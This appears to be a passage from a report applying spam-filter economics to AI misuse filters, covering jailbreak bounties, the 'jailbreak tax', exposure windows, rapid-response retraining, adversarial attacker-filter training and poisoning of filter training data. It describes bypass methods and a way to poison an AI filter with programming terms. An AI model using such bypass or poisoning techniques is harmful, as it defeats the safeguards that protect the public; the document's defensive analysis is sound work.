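Filters can make spam unprofitable long before they block all of it. Storm's pharmacy spam earned $3.93 per million messages after the commission was split. Suppose running the botnet costs $2 per million, which leaves a profit of $1.93. If better filters halve the number of messages that reach people, income falls to just under $2 and the spammer loses a few cents on every million. Sending more only increases the loss, so the spammer has no reason to continue, even though half of the spam that used to get through still does.

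That reasoning holds only if costs rise with volume. Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's main cost was the labour of two or three good programmers, which doesn't depend on how many messages the botnet sends. A spammer with fixed costs can respond to a better filter by sending twice as much, and the researchers list more spam among the effects of filtering. Such a spammer gives up only when there is no spare capacity or nobody new to reach. Storm may have been running out of new people to reach, since its 348 million pharmacy messages went to only 214 million different addresses.

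No single email provider could have made the Storm botnet unprofitable. Kanich and colleagues added test accounts to Storm's address lists and found that Gmail let about one pharmacy message in 15,000 into the inbox, Yahoo one in 58,000 and Hotmail none. If every filter had worked as well as Gmail's, only about 24,000 of the 348 million messages would have reached an inbox, far too few to explain 10,522 visits. Most visitors must have had weaker filters or looked in their spam folders. The three providers accounted for only about 16.5% of the addresses on Storm's lists, so even if they protected their own users almost completely, the spammers would keep most of their market.

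### Cheap domains and scarce banks

Filters interfere with only one step of the spam business. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues examined the later steps. They collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam, traced them to the shops behind them, and placed over 100 orders to see who took the money and shipped the goods. They got payment details for 76 orders, which had gone through only 13 banks. Weighted by spam volume, three of those banks handled payments for over 95% of the advertised goods.

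Levchenko and colleagues judge each possible target by how much spammers would pay to replace it and how much income they would lose in the meantime. By that standard, a target that many spammers share can still be a poor one. One Russian registrar had sold almost 40% of the advertised domain names, but a new name could cost less than a dollar. Hosting started at $30 a month, but a new merchant account took at least five days to open, even through an intermediary, which would also hold back some of the money in case of problems.

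This was a forecast, because Levchenko and colleagues did not cut off any banks. They kept placing orders for another four months and found that many sellers still used the same bank but many others had switched. Sellers could therefore replace their banks, though more slowly than their domain names.

If a user banned by an AI provider needs only a new email address to return, A in the formula is close to zero and bans add almost nothing to the cost of an attack. Requiring a verified company registration makes every ban expensive for the attacker, but it also turns away harmless customers who cannot supply one.

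### Small gains and large costs

An attacker's income is a poor measure of the harm an attack causes. Rao and Reiley (2012) estimate in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised for took in about $200 million worldwide, or about $100 of cost for every dollar of revenue. In a working version of the paper, Reiley and Rao (2012) calculate that the ratio for car theft is only a third as high.

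The ratio is approximate. *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (Digitopoly, 2012), a commentary by an economist who discussed the paper at a conference, gives the spammers' gain as about $300 million, which would lower the ratio to 67. But the $20 billion covers only the United States, and including costs elsewhere would raise the ratio.

Much of the $20 billion is the cost of defence. *The economics of spam* (Hern, 2012), a summary of the paper, lists filtering services and mail servers with over five times the capacity they would otherwise need, as well as wasted time and missed messages. Putting spammers out of business would not save the whole amount, because providers would have to keep their filters running to stop the spammers from coming back.

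### Measuring security by the price of a break

Buyers of software can rarely tell which product is hardest to attack. Schechter's *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* proposed comparing products by their cost to break, which is the cost of finding and exploiting a weakness. A firm can estimate this cost by offering a reward for the first working attack. If somebody claims a $10,000 reward, at least one person was willing to do the work for that price, and a criminal could presumably find someone similar. The firm can test a competitor's product this way too, because it does not need the maker's consent. Schechter also points out that the measurement can continue from the first tests until the product is retired.

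AI companies already pay such rewards, known as bounties, for jailbreaks, but the amount can differ greatly from the cost of the work. In Anthropic's test of its newest two-stage filter, testers spent 1,736 hours and found one high-risk bypass. At $100 an hour, that is about $174,000 of work. Even if Anthropic had paid its maximum reward of $35,000 for the bypass, the testers would have averaged about $20 an hour, so many presumably took part for other reasons or overestimated their chances. But the tester who succeeded needed only 30 hours, worth $3,000 at $100 an hour. An attacker who already knows the right expert might pay about that much, while one who has to hire experts without knowing who will succeed should budget for much more.

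An unclaimed bounty is harder to interpret. The people who could claim it may not have heard of it, may not be eligible, or may do better by keeping the bypass for themselves. They can also sell copies of the bypass to several buyers, each of whom might pay much less than the bounty. Yet many researchers would accept less from a company than from a criminal, because the work is legal and they can take credit for it, so a criminal would have to pay them more than the bounty.

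Bounties are useful for comparisons, but the amount alone is not a reliable estimate of what attackers pay. If a company keeps the questions, rules and pool of testers the same and has to double the reward before anyone succeeds, the filter has probably become harder to beat.

### Attackers who do not need a profit

A spammer whose costs exceed sales will eventually quit. A government that wants another country's secrets, or a person who wants to release a pathogen, isn't trying to make a profit, so the limit is what they can afford. Raising the cost of a working jailbreak from $100 to $10,000 might stop most people who act alone, but it would hardly affect an intelligence service.

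Criminals and state-sponsored groups can use the same tools. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports an FBI warning that both were using Artex, a program that directs AI agents to break into computer systems. A provider that detects such a program can't assume that the attacker will give up when the attack stops being profitable.

The spam calculation therefore applies best to fraud, extortion and other crimes people commit for money. For weapons, a provider would need to know how many potential attackers have the skill and money to mount an attack that costs a given amount. The few who could still mount one after the cost rises may be the most dangerous.

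### Bypasses that make the answers worse

A jailbreak can get an answer out of a model and still leave the attacker with a wrong one. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures this loss as a share of the model's original usefulness. If the model without safeguards answers a share u₀ of questions correctly, and the jailbroken model is correct in a share u₁ of the cases where the jailbreak gets an answer, the tax is

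(u₀ − u₁)/u₀.

Measuring answer quality only in the cases that produce an answer keeps it separate from the attack's success rate. Testers need questions with known answers, so the researchers used school mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, and made the models refuse them for the test.

By the same formula, the two methods that Cunningham and colleagues tested on Claude Opus 4 have taxes of about 56% and 34%, if none of the lost accuracy came from refusals. Multiple-choice tests can understate the loss, because guessing earns points. With four options, a fall from 75% to 50% is a tax of a third, but guessing alone would score 25%, so the model has lost half of its advantage over guessing.

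The effect on an attacker depends on whether the attacker can recognise a wrong answer. Consider a model that is right 90% of the time and a jailbreak with a tax of 30%, which lowers this to 63%. An attacker who wants working code can run each answer and discard the failures. That takes about 1.4 times as many attempts, which hardly matters at $3 each. If errors are independent, an attacker who needs ten correct steps in a row and cannot check any of them has a 35% chance of success with the original model and about a 1% chance with the jailbroken one.

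A low tax on a multiple-choice test may not carry over to long instructions, though, since picking the right option from a list is easier than writing out a procedure. Evaluators who want to estimate how useful an attack is should measure the tax on tasks that resemble the misuse they are worried about.

### What else the attacker could use

An attacker who cannot get past one company's filter may be able to do the job another way. Let V be what an attack is worth with the guarded model, V₀ what it is worth with the best unfiltered alternative, and C₀ the cost of using that alternative. Attacking the guarded model makes sense only if

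C < C₀ + (V − V₀).

If the guarded model and an open model do the job equally well, the attacker will never pay more to get past the filter than the open model costs to run (C₀). Suppose a fraud brings in $1,000 with the guarded model and $800 with an open model that costs $50 to run. The open model leaves a profit of $750, so the fraudster will pay at most $250 per use for the guarded model. If a new open model brings in $950 at the same running cost, that limit drops to $100, even though the filter is the same.

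A filter that costs $1,400 per use to bypass deters this fraudster in both cases, but the fraud can continue with the open model. The filter prevents only the part that the open model cannot do, which was worth $200 before the new model came out and $50 afterwards. A filter can therefore be expensive to bypass and still prevent little harm. The jailbreak tax gives attackers another reason to switch to an open model, because a leading model that loses half its accuracy under attack may be less useful than a weaker one that answers freely.

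Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, from a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the leading models on several measures. Users can run these open models without filters, though the models may refuse some requests because of their training. A year's delay can still be valuable if defenders use it, for example to fix the software vulnerabilities that the newest models can find.

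Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September. Martin quotes the agency's explanation that attackers' costs had fallen largely because hacking tools were widely available, “combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers”. (An API lets programs use a commercial model, and these resellers sell access without permission.) The agency had not seen attackers exploit new kinds of weakness, and it said the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. This fits the idea that many attackers do not need the strongest model.

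Attackers may have chosen open models for their price, or to keep their activity out of a company's logs, so the NCSC's account does not show that filters drove them to those models. Martin's article also gives no prices and no figures for how many attackers used open models and how many bought resold access.

An attacker who uses an open model avoids the provider's filter altogether. Resold access leads to the same guarded model, so the buyer still has to find a bypass unless the reseller supplies one. The buyer does avoid the cost of setting up accounts and some of the loss from bans, which makes A smaller. People buy resold access, which suggests that commercial models are still worth something extra to some attackers.

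Spammers have alternatives too. Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013) describes signs that email spam was declining in 2012, after years in which it made up 80–90% of all email. It also raises the possibility that the spam had moved elsewhere. An email provider would see the same drop whether spam had moved or had declined overall.

### Why a cost figure needs a date

The price of using AI is falling so fast that any estimate of an attack's cost soon becomes too high. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, getting 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost $0.30 per question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004.

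The rate of decline varies by task and over time. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance fell 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly declines of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another.

Only part of an attacker's cost falls at these rates. If a $14,000 bypass consists of $10,000 for running models that search for attacks and $4,000 for an expert's time, a 13-fold drop in model prices over a year reduces the total to about $4,770, and a 3.23-fold drop reduces it to about $7,100. The expert's time soon makes up most of the cost, and further price cuts make little difference until AI can do the expert's work too. The technique for generating universal jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026 is a step toward that.

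Lower prices also help defenders, who can afford to run larger classifiers on more of their traffic. But a stronger filter makes the old estimate of an attack's cost too low. Anyone who publishes such an estimate should state the date, the versions of the model and filter, the prices, and how much of the total was computing and how much was people's time. Readers can then adjust the computing part themselves, but they can't adjust for attack methods invented after the test. Schechter's idea of repeating the measurement for as long as the product is in use is therefore better.

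## How quickly a filter recovers after a bypass

A bypass is worth more to an attacker the longer it keeps working. The exposure window is the time from when a bypass first works until the filter stops it. In that time, the provider has to notice the bypass, label examples of it, retrain the filter or write a new rule, and deploy the new version.

Providers can measure the last three parts from their own records of when staff received the first report, finished labelling the examples, had a new version that passed its tests, and released it to all users. If customers run the filter on their own computers, each customer's window closes only when they install the update.

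The time to notice is harder to measure because nobody records the moment when a bypass first works. After a repair, the provider can estimate that moment by finding the earliest stored conversation that the new filter catches, but bypasses that nobody notices never enter the record. Suppose attackers find ten bypasses in a year, and the provider notices four after one day each and misses the other six. The recorded average will be one day. If better monitoring then uncovers one of the six after 200 days, the average will rise to about 41 days, even though the monitoring has improved.

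Comparing two independent sources gives a rough estimate of how many bypasses both have missed. Suppose a provider's monitoring finds 20 bypasses in a year, outside researchers report 10, and 5 are on both lists. Monitoring found half of the researchers' bypasses. If it also found half of all bypasses, there were about 40, of which 15 are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, since both sources tend to find the same easy ones. A provider can also have testers use a secret bypass on the live system and time how long the staff take to notice.

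### Few long gaps or many short ones

Suppose attackers need 90 days on average to get past filter A, and its provider needs 30 days to repair it. Attackers get past filter B in 10 days on average, but its provider repairs it in one day. After each repair, the attackers start searching again.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one cycle | 120 days | 11 days |
| Share of time open | 25% | 9% |
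| Days open per year | 91 | 33 |
| Bypasses per year | about 3 | about 33 |

B is better against harm that grows with volume. A spammer who sends mail at a steady rate gets a little over a third as much past B as past A. B is also better against misuse that takes weeks of uninterrupted access, since each gap in B lasts only a day.

A may be better where an attacker needs only one success. An attacker with a request ready can use a bypass within minutes of finding it, so even a one-day repair comes too late. If every bypass carries a 1% chance of a serious attack, however long it stays open, the chance of at least one such attack in a year is about 3% with A and 28% with B.

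In practice, some of the danger comes as soon as a gap is found, and the rest builds up while it stays open. Let q be the chance that the finder does serious harm at once, and r the additional chance for each day the gap is open. The expected number of serious attacks per year is about 3(q + 30r) for A and 33(q + r) for B, so A is safer if q is more than about twice r.

This calculation assumes that attackers have only one bypass at a time. If they keep a second in reserve, B's next gap opens the day the first one closes, and B is open for much more than 9% of the time.

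### Blocking a family of attacks after one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of measuring AI filters by how well they recover from a bypass. Attackers had publicly broken several new defences within hours of release, so Peng and colleagues tested how well a filter could block a whole family of jailbreaks once its developers had seen a few examples. They used six jailbreak techniques against GPT-4o and two small open models, each protected by an input filter.

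A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, in the same style but with different harmful requests. Peng and colleagues tried five ways of using these imitations, and retraining the filter on them worked best. With one example of each technique, retraining cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for modified versions. About 12% of attacks succeeded when the filter was retrained without imitations, compared with 1.3% with the full set. Refusals of harmless WildChat prompts hardly rose, although Peng and colleagues acknowledge that training on other WildChat prompts probably helped.

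The test begins when the developers already have an example of a bypass, so it doesn't measure how long they take to notice one. Peng and colleagues also chose the modified versions themselves, and no attacker tried to get past the repaired filter. They warn that rapid response may not be enough if a single answer can do great harm.

Ming and colleagues have since timed repairs to Sangfor's guardrail while it was in use. Staff spend about two hours confirming a threat and preparing at least 30 examples. Language models then take five hours to write about 4,000 training samples and three to check and select them, and training takes another six. The whole repair takes 16 hours, or 24 in the two rounds out of six that needed extra training. The old manual method took 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language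 with little training data, and the staff took over.

These times do not include the review before release or the time it takes to notice the threat. Because the automatic search waits for 30 similar conversations, it would take 15 weeks to flag a new kind of harmful content that turns up twice a week. In that case, cutting the 16 hours further would barely shorten the exposure window.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a filter that updates itself without human help. It searches for public collections of jailbreaks at an interval the user chooses, such as weekly or monthly, and selects the popular ones. The search helps only after someone has published a bypass, and jailbreakers sometimes keep their best methods private.

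### Training a filter against its own attacker

Developers can also generate new attacks themselves instead of waiting for them. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacking program and a filter in turn. The attacker starts with 50 ways of disguising a harmful request, then collects more from public sources and recombines old ones. It keeps those that work against a small test model, and learns which to combine from the filter's decisions. The filter then trains on the resulting prompts, and the attacker tries again. After 20 rounds, the attacker had 200 disguises.

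Later versions of the filter resisted earlier attackers better, but later attackers also did well against earlier versions. For example, an attacker with 150 disguises succeeded on 84% of harmful requests against the filter from the 50-disguise stage.

Qi and colleagues tested the filter on 30 disguises that were held back from training and worked by different mechanisms from the training disguises. The share of these attacks that got through fell from 54% when the attacker had 50 disguises to 26% at the end. When the attacker kept the same 50 disguises throughout, 49% got through. Training against an attacker that kept adding disguises therefore helped the filter block attacks that the system had not generated, but about a quarter still succeeded, even though nobody had tuned them to this filter.

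Attacks tuned by outsiders are a harder test. Qi and colleagues ran their attacker against language models from two earlier projects, MAGIC and LSA, which had also trained attackers and defenders together. The attacker was allowed up to 60 queries per request. It succeeded on 92% to 100% of requests and needed an average of 3 to 21 queries. These defenders were models trained to refuse, so a separate filter might do better, but Qi and colleagues do not report a similar test of their own filter against another team's attacker.

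Sangfor's results help explain why success on generated attacks carries over only in some cases. After training on Sangfor's own examples of three disguises, the guardrail had F1 scores of 92 to 97 on other researchers' versions of the same disguises. It gained much less on disguises it had not yet trained on. Five rounds of repairs raised its F1 score on the sixth threat only from 58 to 69, and training on that threat then raised it to 97. A filter's success on its developer's own attacks is thus a reasonable guide to its success on outsiders' versions of the same techniques, but a poor guide to its success on techniques the developer has not thought of.

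### What a quick repair can break

A filter retrained mainly on new attacks can learn to treat unusual wording as a sign of harm. Qi and colleagues avoided much of this by also training on disguised harmless prompts. Their filter allowed 98.8% of a set of everyday questions and 80% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. These figures fell to 81.5% and 59% when they left out the disguised harmless prompts, and to 58.2% and 25% when they left out all harmless prompts. The catch rate rose in both cases, so a team in a hurry that checked only the catch rate would have preferred the filters that blocked more harmless requests.

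A careful repair can also reduce false alarms. Sangfor's original guardrail caught 97% of harmful role-play prompts but also blocked 67% of harmless ones. After the repair, it blocked less than 2% of the harmless prompts and caught as many harmful ones as before.

Retraining a filter on a new threat can also make old attacks work again, because it can overwrite what the filter learned about earlier threats. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) proposes using separate filters for different threats and a router that chooses between them. Developers can then add a filter for a new threat and update the router without changing the old filters. The updated router could still send an old attack to the wrong filter.

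Ming and colleagues instead retrain the guardrail from its base model each time, on all the data they have kept. They release the new version only if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any old one. The score on the first threat was 96.7 after the first round and still 96.2 after the sixth.

This check compares each version only with the one before, so a guardrail could lose four points in each of five rounds, 20 in total, and pass every time. It also cannot cover threats that nobody has found yet. In the fifth round, extra training improved the scores on all the threats seen so far, but lowered the score from 73 to 69 on the disguise that became the sixth threat.

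### When adversaries supply the training data

Providers repair their filters with examples from adversaries, who can design those examples to do damage. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) discusses a claim by the email security company Postini that spammers could cause false alarms by adding ordinary words to their messages. When users reported the spam, the filter would learn to treat those words as signs of spam.

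In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that an attacker could disrupt SpamBayes, an open-source filter that learns a score for each word, by poisoning its training mail. They wrote messages that each contained 90,000 words common in online discussions, and trained the filter on them as spam. When these messages made up just 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Checking the labels would not have helped, because the messages really were spam. Their size would have been easier to notice, since at 2% of the messages they contained over six times as many words as all the other mail combined.

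Nelson and colleagues also tried to block a specific message, as a dishonest contractor might do with a competitor's bid. The attacker sends spam containing words the bid is likely to use. With 300 such messages and a mailbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the target messages.

Nelson and colleagues' defence trained small filters with and without each suspicious message, and rejected any message that made them much less accurate on other mail. It caught every message from the mass attack and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the attack on a single message because the damage appears only when the targeted message arrives.

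An attacker could try the same with an AI filter by filling obvious jailbreaks with ordinary programming terms. The aim is for the retrained filter to block programmers, so that the provider has to loosen it. Ming and colleagues require a person to confirm each threat, partly to make such attacks harder. But a reviewer who checks only whether a prompt is a jailbreak would correctly confirm these, just as users correctly reported the spam. Training the filter on harmless prompts that use the same terms should protect it better.

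### Filters that detect their own decline

An automatic warning that a filter is getting worse could shorten the time it takes to notice a bypass. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) describes a group of classifiers for blog spam that detects when its accuracy may be falling and retrains itself without new human labels. It stayed accurate while retraining much less often than it would have on a fixed schedule.

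Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to jailbreaks in *AdaptiveGuard*. Their filter measures how far a prompt's internal representation is from those of its training data, and updates itself when the distance is large. In their tests, it flagged 95.5% of jailbreaks of unfamiliar kinds and needed a median of two training updates to reach its best catch rate on a new attack. They had used other jailbreaks to teach it what unfamiliar prompts look like, which probably helped.

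AdaptiveGuard did worse on Sangfor's six threats. For two of them, both kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language, it raised no alarm and never adapted. On the other four it flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples. The alarm detects unfamiliar prompts, but the filter may handle some of those correctly, and a harmful request in plain language may look familiar. Such an alarm can therefore supplement reports from people but not replace them.

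### How AI companies find and repair bypasses

Anthropic's response to the Amazon researchers' bypass shows how the stages can overlap. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, and Anthropic suspended it on 12 June because of the resulting export controls. On 30 June the company announced a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and it restored access the next day. Without the suspension, the bypass could have kept working for about three weeks. The suspension limited that to at most three days, but it also shut out every legitimate user.

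The new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. That June, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms as the company refined its classifiers against new threats. False alarms can take longer to fix than bypasses. Anthropic updated its overly strict biology filter on 7 August, 59 days after launch.

Companies must also decide which bypasses to repair first. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools scores 0, and staff can raise a score if no quick repair is possible. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start putting preliminary countermeasures in place as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but it does not limit how long confirmation may take. It is also setting up a team to monitor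 the main reporting channels around the clock.

Bounties can alert a company to bypasses before attackers use them. In an earlier programme, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a classifier system it had not yet released. If a company repairs a bypass before release, the public exposure window is zero. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty for biological misuse into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, which helps stop bypasses from spreading but may also prevent outsiders from learning how long repairs take.

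Some bypasses already exist when a model comes out. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks known to 0DIN, a company that runs bounties, worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8. 0DIN has a commercial interest in such findings, and the count doesn't measure how much harm each jailbreak could do. The exposure window for these 11 opened at launch, and its length depended on how soon Anthropic found out about them.

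## What counts as durable protection

Attackers keep getting past filters and providers keep repairing them. Whether that amounts to durable protection depends on the definition, and there are four main candidates:

1. Unchanged filter: the miss rate and the false alarm rate stay below fixed limits for a stated period, although nobody updates the filter.
2. Maintained filter: the error rates stay below the same limits, and the updates needed to keep them there cost no more than a stated amount per year.
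3. Unprofitable attack: throughout the period, the cheapest attack costs more than it is worth to the attacker.
4. Bounded losses: the total harm stays below a stated limit, even if the filter stops nothing for part of the period.

### Where each definition breaks down

Few filters under attack would meet the unchanged-filter definition for long. Cormack and Lynam's fixed SpamAssassin rules got worse within nine months, as did Piet and colleagues' jailbreak detector when nobody retrained it. Some techniques at Hotmail worked well on a broad range of old mail, but spammers adapted to them within a week of deployment. A filter can also meet this definition while users become less safe. If it always misses 1% of attacks and the number of attacks grows tenfold, ten times as many get through.

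Sangfor's guardrail, which staff and language models usually repaired in 16 hours, comes close to meeting the maintained-filter definition. That definition is inadequate when an attacker needs only one success. Suppose a filter misses 1% of attacks on 364 days of the year and all of them on the remaining day. If attacks arrive evenly, its average miss rate is 1.3%, but an attacker who needs a single answer can get it on the day the filter misses everything.

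A definition of durable protection based on whether attacks are unprofitable is little help against attackers who do not need a profit, such as intelligence services. A filter can also meet this definition simply because an open model does the same job for less money, in which case the filter prevents little harm.

All three definitions assume that the filter is running. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. Nobody in those exchanges needed to bypass the classifiers, and testing the classifiers would not have revealed the gap. Only other safeguards, such as the model's own refusals or the company's knowledge of who the contractors were, could have limited the possible harm.

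Only the bounded-losses definition covers such a failure. However, a system can meet that definition even if its filter is useless, for example if a bank reverses every fraudulent payment. And for a weapon that could start a pandemic, nobody can name a limit on losses that would be both credible and acceptable.

### What "99.9% blocked" measures

Email is the longest-running test of these definitions among filtered systems. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* reports that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, gave the same figure and added that Gmail blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. At those rates, up to about 15 million unwanted messages a day could still reach inboxes. Neither page explains how Google counts the messages it misses, and it can count only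 those that somebody recognises.

Google also reported, in *The mail you want, not the spam you don’t* (Somanchi, 2015), that less than 0.1% of the mail in an average Gmail inbox was spam. If a share σ of incoming mail is spam and the filter misses a share m of it, spam makes up about σm/(σm + 1 − σ) of the inbox. ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning* reported that 50–70% of the messages Gmail received in 2017 were spam. At that level, a miss rate of 0.1% would make 0.1% to 0.23% of the inbox spam, which roughly agrees with Google's inbox figure.

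Google already claimed "over 99.9%" in 2017. Because that is a lower limit, it cannot show a trend. The miss rate could have risen ninefold since then, from 0.01% to 0.09%, and the claim would still be true. The figure also doesn't measure how well Gmail stops rare attacks. If the 15 billion messages included a million targeted phishing emails and Gmail missed every one, its overall miss rate would rise by less than 0.01 percentage points.

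The claim also leaves out false alarms. Somanchi said that less than 0.05% of wanted mail landed in the spam folder, but that figure doesn't count wanted mail that Gmail refused to accept, because refused mail never reaches the folder.

The 99.9% figure also includes the effect of protections other than content filtering. In a security whitepaper, Google credits its machine learning models "in conjunction with our other protections". If other checks stopped 90% of spam first, a content filter that caught 99% of the rest would bring the total to 99.9%.

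### Knowing who sent the message

One of those checks is sender authentication, which tests whether a message comes from the domain it names. With SPF, a domain's owner lists the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature. DMARC ties these checks to the address the recipient sees and lets the owner tell other providers what to do with mail that fails. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* requires all three from anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Google introduced the rule in February 2024 and began enforcing it more strictly in November 2025.

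Kumaran reports that an earlier, looser requirement cut the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received by 75%. *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, a blog post by Valimail, which sells authentication services, cites a Google figure of 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024. Both figures measure unauthenticated mail, not spam. A legitimate newsletter that starts signing its mail lowers the count just as a blocked forgery does, and spammers can register domains and sign their own mail. When SenderID, an early authentication system, came out in 2004, spammers at first used it more than legitimate senders did.

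Authentication helps mainly because it lets a provider keep a record of each sender's behaviour. Google tells bulk senders to keep the share of their mail that users report as spam below 0.1% and never to let it reach 0.3%, which is 15 reports for someone who sends 5,000 messages a day. Senders above 0.3% lose access to Google's help with delivery problems until they stay below it for seven days in a row. A spammer with a bad record can buy a new domain cheaply, so Google also expects senders to increase their volume gradually and enforces its rules faster on new domains.

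### The McColo shutdown

Companies can also cut off the computers that spammers depend on. McColo, a hosting company in California, housed the control servers of several large botnets. On 11 November 2008, its two internet providers disconnected it after a *Washington Post* investigation. Google (2009) saw spam fall by 70%, but by January spam had risen 156% from that low, to about 77% of its former level. According to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009), spam was back to its old level in the second half of March.

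If the recovery was roughly steady, the shutdown prevented about 1.4 months' worth of spam (half of 70%, over four months). That is a lot for one disconnection, but it may be hard to repeat. eWeek quotes a Google employee who thought spammers were adopting new strategies to avoid another such shutdown.

Estimates of the initial drop in spam ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus, which publishes lists of addresses that send spam, measured a drop of about 60% in delivery attempts. It suspected that the lowest estimates came from places that counted spam only after such blocklists had removed much of it.

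Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, found evidence for this at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. On some days before the shutdown, the provider rejected 900,000 messages for being addressed to people who did not exist. Afterwards it rejected about 50,000 a day. The number of messages that blocklists stopped also fell by a larger proportion than spam as a whole. This happened because much of the spam they were good at catching had disappeared, not because the blocklists had become worse. The share of spam that each method stops therefore depends on which spammers are active, so content filtering cannot be credited with a fixed percentage.

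### Was spam contained or only made tolerable?

The main evidence that providers contained spam is how little of it users see. By Google's figures, spam was a tiny part of the average inbox even though at least half of incoming mail was spam. There is also little sign that filters are becoming less effective. In the TREC tests, spam collected two years later was no harder to classify.

However, the attacks never stopped. Google still blocks nearly 10 million spam messages a minute, and 63% of the malicious documents it blocks differ from one day to the next, so it has to keep learning to recognise new ones. Rao and Reiley estimate that defence makes up much of what spam costs Americans. Some of the work has moved to legitimate senders, who now have to authenticate their mail, offer one-click unsubscribing and monitor their complaint rates.

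Email filtering therefore fails the unchanged-filter definition. It also appears to fail the unprofitable-attack definition, since people probably wouldn't keep sending so much spam if it never made money. For customers of the large providers, it meets the maintained-filter definition, and the providers have been willing to pay for that maintenance for two decades. It meets the bounded-losses definition for ordinary advertising, because a missed message does little harm, but not for phishing, where one stolen password can be very expensive. It is fair to call ordinary spam in a Gmail inbox "contained", but keeping it contained requires continued spending.

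### Which of email's advantages AI providers share

AI providers also use several layers of protection. For example, a 2024 plan that Anthropic (2026) still publishes combines access controls, real-time filters, slower monitoring afterwards and rapid repair. But email providers had three advantages that AI providers only partly share.

Mass attacks are hard to hide. A spammer who writes to millions of people, for example, will reach trap accounts and users who complain. But someone who gets a dangerous answer from a chatbot has no reason to report it, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors make dangerous biology look like ordinary research. Some misuse of AI, such as distillation, does happen in bulk and is easier to notice.

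An AI provider can see the request, the answer and everything else the account has done, so monitoring across conversations can catch someone who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from fraud to biological misuse. All but one involved models less capable than Fable and Mythos. The newest models may be better protected, but Fable 5 had been out for less than three months of the period, and the report covers only misuse that Anthropic detected.

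Privacy limits this kind of monitoring because some business customers want a provider to keep none of their conversations. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines keeping no conversations with automated checks for misuse. Such checks can flag misuse as it happens, but the provider cannot later run a better filter on conversations it has not kept. Monitoring can also miss a task that users spread over several accounts or companies.

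Email providers can also identify bulk senders. AI companies could do better at identifying their customers because they can refuse service until customers prove who they are, while email providers have to accept mail from strangers. Anthropic exempts some users from its filters after checking their organisation, its security and its compliance with company policies. These exemptions make strict filters for everyone else easier to justify.

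An email sender's reputation is informative because bulk senders leave thousands of messages to judge them by. But an attacker who needs only ten answers from an AI model leaves almost no record, and one who buys a stolen account gets somebody else's good record. Identity checks also do nothing about open models. The checks seem most useful against attackers who need many attempts and so face many bans.

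Email filters and AI filters differ most in how many misses they can tolerate. Gmail could let 15 million unwanted messages through every day and still be a good service, but a filter against biological weapons that stopped 99.9% of serious attempts might still fail disastrously. Email is therefore a good model for protection against distillation and small-scale fraud. For weapons, it is useful more as a guide to measuring protection than as a reason for optimism. Unlike email providers, AI companies can withdraw the model in an emergency, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026.

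### From bypass time to estimated risk

When even a few missed attacks matter, a provider needs a way to estimate harm from test results. One format for this is a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), following Britain's Ministry of Defence, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The simplest safety case for misuse is that the model isn't capable enough to help attackers. Once the model is capable enough, the developer has to argue that its safeguards are sufficient.

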